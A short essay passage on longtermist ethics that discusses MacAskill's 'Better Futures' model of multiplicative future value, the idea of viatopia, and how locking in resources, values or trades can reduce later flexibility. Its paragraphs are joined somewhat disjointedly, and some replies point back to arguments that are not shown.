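A single mistake could greatly reduce the value of the future. In a simple model from *Better Futures*, that value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and variety. Imagine a society that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on a fifth. Its average score is 0.74, but the product is less than 0.07. One error therefore ruins the future only if success in other areas can't make up for it. If it can, the average is a better measure, and the society has done fairly well.

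One reply is that people could keep their shares without locking in their values, because the influence that Christiano wants humans to keep is flexible. Someone who owns 1% of the world's resources can change their mind about chickens and spend that 1% differently.

MacAskill has a similar aim, which he calls *viatopia*. This is a state of society from which people can reach a near-best future without knowing in advance what that future will be like. A society in this state would face little risk of catastrophe, many moral outlooks could flourish in it, and people would make major decisions carefully. He thinks it would be a great mistake to commit now to one vision of the future.

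This reply is weak because people may not use the time they have. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that most people today would be confused by the idea of reflecting on what is good, expect their views not to change, or dislike the person they might become. Methods that protect a share can also make it less flexible. An owner could tell an AI to reinvest a fortune for a thousand years and let later people decide how to spend it. But if the owner also fixes the fortune's purpose, to stop heirs from wasting the money, nobody can correct a mistake in that purpose.

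MacAskill worries that a society might fear moral error so much that it becomes meddling or paranoid and stifles the freedom and openness people need to learn.

Trade can reduce flexibility too. Someone who wants only a comfortable life might sell every claim to distant galaxies, then decide a century later that those galaxies should have been full of happy people. But if everyone waits until they know what they want, many may want the same galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people might be more willing to agree now on a fair process for reflecting and deciding, while nobody knows what they will want afterwards. They could do that and leave most of the galaxies undivided until the process was complete.
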